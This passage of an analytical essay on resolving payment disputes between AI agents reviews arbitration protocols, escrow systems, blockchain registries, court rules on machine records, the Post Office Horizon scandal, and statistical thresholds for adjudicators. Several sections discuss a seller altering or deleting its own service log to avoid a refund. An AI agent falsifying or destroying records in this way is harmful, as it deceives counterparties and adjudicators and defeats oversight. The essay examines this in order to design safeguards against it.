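Stone supplies sample code that turns a ruling into a payment instruction. Anyone with the case file can run it offline and should get the same result. The code checks the hashes and signatures, and whether a trusted registry had accredited the arbitrator at the time of signing. But it checks only one arbitrator's signature and doesn't check that the arbitrator is on the panel assigned to the case. Read literally, the code would let any accredited arbitrator order a refund alone. Because the latest valid ruling takes precedence, that arbitrator could also reverse a "final" appeal by signing a new ruling afterwards. The code also requires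 an arbitrator's ruling in every case, including those that are supposed to bypass arbitrators.

Programmers could fix all of this fairly easily. The choice of arbitrators is a harder problem, because SwarmSync decides who is in the pool. The draw uses a *verifiable random function*, a calculation that uses a secret key to produce a random-looking result that others can check afterwards. This prevents the parties from picking their panel, but if the pool is biased, the panel will be too. The draft also does not specify who holds the key. The key holder could work out which panel each possible wording of a claim would produce, and help a favoured party choose the wording that gives it the best panel.

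Stone acknowledges that one operator could capture the arbitrator pool. He suggests including arbitrators from different operators and model providers, and having an independent panel recheck a random sample of rulings. The recheck would probably help more, since different models often make the same mistakes.

### Where do the statistics come from?

To support his division of disputes, Stone claims that about 40% of Kleros cases depend on ambiguous terms and that automatic systems at companies such as eBay and Upwork resolve between 60% and 95% of disputes. The draft cites only the project's home page for the Kleros figure and no source for eBay.

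According to the acknowledgements, the protocol came out of a brainstorming session among nine AI agents in April 2026 (the draft thanks ten by name). Stone credits the Kleros figure to an agent called Archaeologist, and the fees and time limits to another called Quantifier. The 40% could still be right, and ambiguous wording clearly causes many disputes, as it did in the Polymarket cases. But the number isn't reliable until someone checks it against a sample of Kleros rulings. The eBay figure is also a poor guide to disputes with conflicting evidence, because many of the disputes eBay's software settles are over unpaid bids.

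### Has anyone used either protocol?

There seems to be no public record of a real dispute decided under either protocol. Kotecha calls Consulate the protocol's "first production deployment" but does not describe any cases. His draft lists a GPT-4 arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases and a fairness score of 0.91, but only as sample data to show programmers the format.

Stone requires a 90-day trial before a full launch and lists the results that would justify launching. Software must settle at least 60% of disputes, no more than 2% of filings may be frivolous, and arbitrators may miss no more than 5% of their deadlines. The typical purchase must also have at least one useful acceptance check. These are sensible measures, but they don't include how often the rulings are correct. The last condition is that nobody has challenged the Arbitration Mandate in court. A service with no customers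 would meet that condition, and a failed challenge would be better evidence that the mandate is enforceable. The September version still lists all the questions for the trial as unresolved.

### Recording the terms

The American Arbitration Association has taken a less ambitious approach. Its chief executive, Bridget McCormack, and David Fisher, head of the legal technology company Integra Ledger, wrote the white paper *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* (Fisher and McCormack, 2026). The association's four questions about disputes between agents, mentioned earlier, come from this paper, which proposes a layer of evidence to answer each one. The layers don't have to be perfect, and they should be stricter when more money is at stake, since a $2 purchase of data does not need the same checks as a €5 million contract.

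If each agent keeps its own record of the terms, it is unclear which record is authoritative when the two disagree. The paper identifies this problem, which runs through the translation case, and proposes a permanent record that neither party controls. It describes blockchains as particularly suitable for this.

They also argue that a cheat would have to defeat all four layers. That is plausible for an impostor, but a seller could pass every check honestly and then change a figure in its log from 240 milliseconds to 190. The four layers would make such a seller easier to find and sue, but would not detect the change.

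In June 2026 the two organisations launched a standard based on these ideas. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that an agent retrieves the terms before it pays and checks them against a hash. The hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can hash its copy and show that the result matches the recorded hash. Like AP2's checkout record, this would help in the translation case only if the terms specified a clock.

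The terms can also name a forum for disputes. The Legal Context Protocol's sample file uses the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules, with New York as the jurisdiction. The association would benefit if many companies copied the sample, although the standard is free and allows other forums.

The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the standard does not solve model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority. For frequent, cheap transactions, the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* suggests having trusted software observe whether the seller delivers what it promised, because resolving disputes afterwards would cost too much. The gateway described earlier would do this for translations that cost 0.6 cents each.

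### Blockchain registries and escrow for agents

*ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for keeping public information about agents on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Fisher and McCormack, it was drafted in August 2025 and has run on Ethereum's main network since January 2026. It defines three registries. The first gives each agent a portable identity, the second holds the agent's reputation, and the third records the results of independent checks of what the agent can do.

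These registries would be most useful before the translation deal, when the buyer's agent could look up the seller's agent and avoid it if it had a history of complaints. They help much less once a dispute starts. None of them includes a procedure for deciding who gets the $600, and an independent checker could measure how quickly the seller answers calls today but not how quickly it answered them last month.

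Abba Baba (2026), a company that runs a marketplace for agents, adds escrow and a way to decide disputes. If the seller does not submit proof of delivery in time, the buyer is automatically refunded. Otherwise, either agent can submit hashes or logs, and complex cases go to what the company calls a pre-selected pool of people or agents with good reputations. In the company's February description, the escrow runs on Base Sepolia, a network for testing blockchain software, so the description is not evidence of how the system performs with real money.

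In Stone's escrow system, the seller gets paid if the buyer does nothing for 72 hours, while in Abba Baba's, the buyer gets a refund if the seller submits nothing. Abba Baba's rule makes sense for the translation service because the seller, who has the server log, must submit evidence first. But the seller can meet that requirement by submitting the log, which shows 96.2% of calls on time, and the case then goes to the arbiters with the same two conflicting records.

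Abba Baba argues that human review, which it says takes 48 to 72 hours, is too slow for agents that make decisions in seconds. The delay could be a serious problem for an agent that needs the money for its next purchase. But it is a weak reason to exclude human reviewers from the translation case, where the service took a month and the $600 can stay in escrow for another three days.

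## Which rules of evidence should the parties agree on beforehand?

None of these protocols specifies how far an adjudicator should trust a log that one of the parties wrote. Courts have decades of experience with machine-generated records, so their rules are a useful starting point for a contract. But arbitrators and private dispute services usually don't have to follow court rules, so if the buyer and seller want a rule, they have to agree on one.

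### Machine records in US courts

US federal courts distinguish a record's authenticity from its reliability. A record is *authentic* if it is what a party says it is, such as the log that the seller's server wrote in June. It is *reliable* if its contents are likely to be correct.

Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lists evidence that a party can authenticate without calling a witness. Two of its paragraphs, in force since December 2017, cover digital records:

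- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system. A qualified person certifies in writing that the system produces an accurate result. For the server log, this could be the seller's engineer.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. A qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, usually after comparing their hashes.

Under both paragraphs, the party must give the other side advance notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. The certificate only replaces the witness, so the buyer can still argue that the log is wrong. If the seller changed 240 milliseconds to 190 before anyone made a copy, a 902(14) certificate would still be accurate, because the copy would match the altered log.

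An older provision, Rule 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate a record by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system produces accurate results. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a memo to the rule-makers criticised this wording for confusing authentication with reliability. The memo also warned that repealing the provision could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

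Rule 702 requires a human expert's opinion to be based on sufficient data and reliable methods. But a party might offer an AI system's conclusion through a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The version of the proposed Rule 707 published in August 2025 applied Rule 702's standards to any "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

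Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the term, taken literally, includes a computer printout. In May 2026, the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and revised it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice. A party offering such evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

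The rule may never take effect. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent it back for further study in June, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium to discuss whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

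Rule 707 would probably not apply to the seller's log, because a list of times is not an opinion. It could apply if the seller's AI system analysed the log and concluded that the buyer's own network had caused the 3,400 late calls.

The committee is also considering a draft Rule 901(c) for *deepfakes*, convincing fakes made with AI. A party that calls a recording a deepfake would have to produce evidence of fabrication before the other side had to show that the recording was probably genuine. Judges have seldom needed such a rule so far. Only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

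### The English presumption and the Post Office

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If one party shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the record has to prove that the software worked.

The rule used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer's record was inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the presumption replaced section 69 in 2000, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

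The Post Office scandal showed the danger of presuming that a computer is right. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office introduced Fujitsu's accounting software, Horizon, in its branches. Faults in Horizon made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office demanded repayment from the *sub-postmasters*, the self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Dillon puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900 in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*.

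In 2019, the High Court found that Horizon had contained errors that could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had also been fighting an appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

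A sub-postmaster could in theory have defeated the presumption by showing that Horizon might be faulty, but the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the records that contained evidence of faults. The buyer in the translation case would have the same problem if the contract presumed that the seller's log was accurate. The buyer would need evidence from the seller's server to challenge the log, but couldn't get that evidence without first challenging the log.

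Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025 and has still not published its promised summary of the responses. In February 2026, the legal charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence in criminal cases (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). By March, peers expected the government to change the rules of criminal procedure instead and leave the presumption in place. One peer asked for matching changes in civil cases, which would include a dispute like the one over translation. Baroness Kidron asked how people could challenge a record without proper access to the system that produced it.

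Going back to section 69 would create other problems. The ministry points out that the section could now cover text messages and social media posts. The ministry would prefer to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exclude what a device merely records, such as photographs and breathalyser readings. The seller's log doesn't fit neatly into either category. Each call time is arguably a recording, but the 96.2% is calculated by software, which could miscount retries.

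As a compromise, the contract could require the adjudicator to presume that a third party's log is accurate, but to presume the same of a party's own log only if that party provided the raw entries and a list of known faults. The other side could then challenge the log by pointing to a specific discrepancy, without having to explain what went wrong inside the server.

### How sure should the adjudicator be?

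An adjudicator who is unsure can make two mistakes: order a refund that the seller does not owe, or refuse one that it does. Let *p* be the probability that the seller broke its promise, *W* the cost of a wrong refund and *D* the cost of a wrong refusal. Ordering the refund has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, because it is a mistake only if the seller kept its promise. Refusing it has an expected cost of *p* × *D*. The adjudicator should therefore order the refund when:

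(1 − *p*) × *W* < *p* × *D*

Rearranging gives:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If both mistakes cost $600, the threshold is 50%, the ordinary civil standard. It rises when a wrong refund does more damage than a wrong refusal:

| Situation | Cost of a wrong refund | Cost of a wrong refusal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the $600 is at stake | $600 | $600 | 50% |
| The ruling also costs the seller $600 of other business | $1,200 | $600 | 67% |
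| The ruling also brings an $1,800 fine for lying | $2,400 | $600 | 80% |
| Without the refund, the buyer loses another $600 | $600 | $1,200 | 33% |

The 75% standard in the first section would make sense if a wrong refund cost three times as much as a wrong refusal.

The adjudicator can use different thresholds of certainty for different consequences. If it is 65% sure that the seller fell short, it could order the refund but not the fine, which should also require evidence that the seller lied. Demanding 80% certainty for both would deny many buyers a refund they are probably owed.

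The formula depends on accurate cost estimates. A seller that expects to defend many claims has an incentive to exaggerate the cost of a wrong refund, and a buyer has an incentive to understate it. Companies that both buy and sell through agents are better placed to choose a fair figure. The adjudicator's probability is also a rough judgement, so the difference between a 67% and a 70% threshold would hardly matter.

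### Who should lose when a record is missing?

Suppose the seller had to keep the only log of the server's times, and the log is gone. The contract could make the claimant lose, make the party that should have kept the record lose, or split the money. The table gives the effect of each rule on the $600 if there is no other useful evidence:

| Rule | Gain from deleting the log for a seller that owes the refund | Cost to a seller that kept its promise but lost the log by accident | Loss to a buyer that deserved the refund |
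|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant loses | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| The party that should have kept the log loses | $0 | $600 | $0 |
| The parties split the money | $300 | $300 | $300 |

If the claimant loses whenever a record is missing, the seller can keep the money by deleting the record. This rule is especially hard on small buyers, who are less likely to have their own measurements. Its main advantage is that it protects sellers from people who file claims hoping that a record has disappeared.

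A rule that the party responsible for a missing log loses the dispute removes that reward for deletion. This rule can be harsh on a small seller whose only disk fails, but the expected cost is modest. If 1% of its monthly logs disappear, a seller that always keeps its promises loses $6 a month on average. It could avoid most of this loss by storing an encrypted copy of its logs with a third party every night.

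This rule has two weaknesses. First, it can give the buyer a reason to destroy the seller's log, for example by overloading its server, so the contract should make an exception when the other side caused the loss. Second, it doesn't punish deletion. If an intact log would expose the seller to an $1,800 fine for lying, the seller saves money by deleting it and paying the $600. A proven deletion should therefore carry the same fine as a false entry.

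Splitting the money gives a dishonest seller $300 for deleting its log, and gives a buyer with a hopeless claim $300 whenever the log is missing. A split makes more sense when a third party loses the record and neither principal is to blame.

US federal courts are more forgiving towards a party that loses digital evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Intent is hard to prove when a deliberate deletion looks like a storage failure. For a $600 contract, it seems better to require proof of intent for the fine but not for the refund.

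The seller shouldn't automatically lose the whole case because a few log entries are missing. The contract could instead count each missing call as late. If 96.2% of the calls still in the log were on time, the seller could lose about 1,200 of the 100,000 entries and still meet the 95% target. It would have little to gain by deleting late calls, because they would count as late anyway. This works only if there is another record of how many calls were made, because the parties can't tell from the seller's log alone whether it is complete.

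### Timing a random sample

The parties could also hire a third party to time a sample of calls at an agreed point on the network. For example, it might pick 400 of the buyer's calls at random and find that 372 (93%) were on time.

A random sample can differ from the true rate by chance. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this difference. If the true rate was exactly 95%, the standard error for 400 calls is:

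√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) = 0.0109

The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the result is about 1.8 standard errors below the target. A seller with a true rate of 95% would do at least this badly in about 5% of samples.

The sample settles which clock to use, and neither party can have altered the measurements. It is also good evidence that the seller fell short, though some doubt remains because a 95% confidence interval for the true rate, roughly 90.5% to 95.5%, includes the target.

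The probability that the seller kept its promise also depends on how common shortfalls are, so it is not 5%. Suppose that sellers who fall short have rates spread evenly between 90% and 95%, and the others between 95% and 98%. If half of sellers fall short, the sample raises the probability of a breach from 50% to about 95%. If only one in ten falls short, the probability rises from 10% to about 67%, which is enough for a refund at the ordinary civil standard but not for a fine at the 80% threshold.

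A simpler option is to agree in advance that the seller owes a refund whenever fewer than 95% of the sampled calls are on time. With 400 calls, a seller whose true rate is 96.2% would wrongly have to pay about 9% of the time, and a seller whose true rate is 92.8% would wrongly avoid paying about 5% of the time. Quadrupling the sample to 1,600 calls halves the standard error and reduces both risks to less than 1%.

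Larger samples help much less when the true rate is close to the target. If the true rate is 94.8%, the third party would have to time about 32,000 of the 100,000 calls before the gap between that rate and the target equalled two standard errors. It might as well time all of them, as the gateway described earlier would. Sampling is more useful when each check is expensive, such as when a bilingual reviewer has to grade translations.

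The third party should time the buyer's ordinary calls rather than send recognisable test calls, because a seller that knew which calls were in the sample could answer those faster. The contract should also fix the sample size and allow only one sample. If a seller at 92.8% could ask for five samples of 400 and use the best one, it would have more than a one-in-five chance of passing.

### Terms to fix before dealing

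To make the seller's promise auditable in the sense that Zhao and colleagues define, the parties could agree on the following terms:

| Term | Possible wording | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Where and how to measure | "The gateway times each call from forwarding the request to receiving the complete reply. Retries count separately." | Two accurate logs give different results |
| Second record | "A company that neither party controls runs the gateway and sends both parties a hash of its log every night." | The only log belongs to a party that gains by changing it |
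| Retention | "The gateway and both parties keep their logs for 90 days after the month ends. Claims close after 30 days." | The evidence disappears before the dispute ends |
| Confidentiality | "The gateway stores times and hashes, not texts. Only the adjudicator and the parties' experts may see raw logs." | A party has a legitimate reason to withhold its log |
| Default on silence | "If a party does not provide a log it had to keep within five days, the adjudicator assumes that the log supports the other side." | A party gains by hiding or deleting evidence |
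| Adjudicator | "Software compares the logs. A named service decides the remaining questions. A refund requires a probability above 50%, and a fine requires 80%." | The parties argue about who decides and how sure they must be |
| Appeal | "Either party may appeal to a human reviewer within seven days. The money stays in escrow until then." | Nobody corrects an obvious mistake |

An appeal is useful only if the losing party knows why it lost. Brandes argues that a reader of a decision should be able to explain it, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. Only two of the platforms' own explanations covered why the matter was open to doubt, what the decision depended on, whether anyone could reproduce it, or how to challenge it. The contract could require the adjudicator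 to give its reasons when it rules, so that it can't invent better ones once a party appeals.

The main argument for agreeing on these terms early is that once the buyer has a log with 92.8% of calls on time, each side will favor the clock that supports its case. By then it is also too late to time last month's calls. The terms can prevent some disputes, because a seller that knows the gateway is timing its calls has less reason to deny a shortfall.

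The most obvious objection is cost. If 1% of purchases lead to a dispute, as on eBay, the average amount in dispute is $6 for a $600 purchase and 40 cents for a $40 purchase. Spending $50 to negotiate evidence rules would be wasteful for either. Standard terms that agents reuse in thousands of deals would cost much less per deal, but a gateway still costs money to run. For very small purchases, a cheap refund policy may be better than any rule of evidence.

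Unequal bargaining power is a more serious problem. A large seller can insist on its own clock, its own log and its own decision, much as Google Cloud does in its translation terms. Agreeing beforehand would then only let the buyer know sooner that it will lose. The EU directive on unfair contract terms gives consumers some protection. It lists terms that may be unfair, including those that unduly restrict the evidence available to a consumer or shift the burden of proof onto them. But it doesn't protect companies that buy translations, even small ones.

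Standard terms can also make unequal power worse if a dominant platform writes them. A marketplace that earns its fees from sellers could make its own subsidiary the gateway operator, or let sellers delete their logs after 14 days while buyers have 30 days to claim. Few people would notice such a clause, but a careful buyer's agent could quickly compare the two deadlines. Its principal could then choose another marketplace, if there was one. Otherwise, the law would have to provide a remedy, such as a right to the raw log that no contract could take away. Such a right could have helped the sub-postmasters, who couldn't choose different accounting software.
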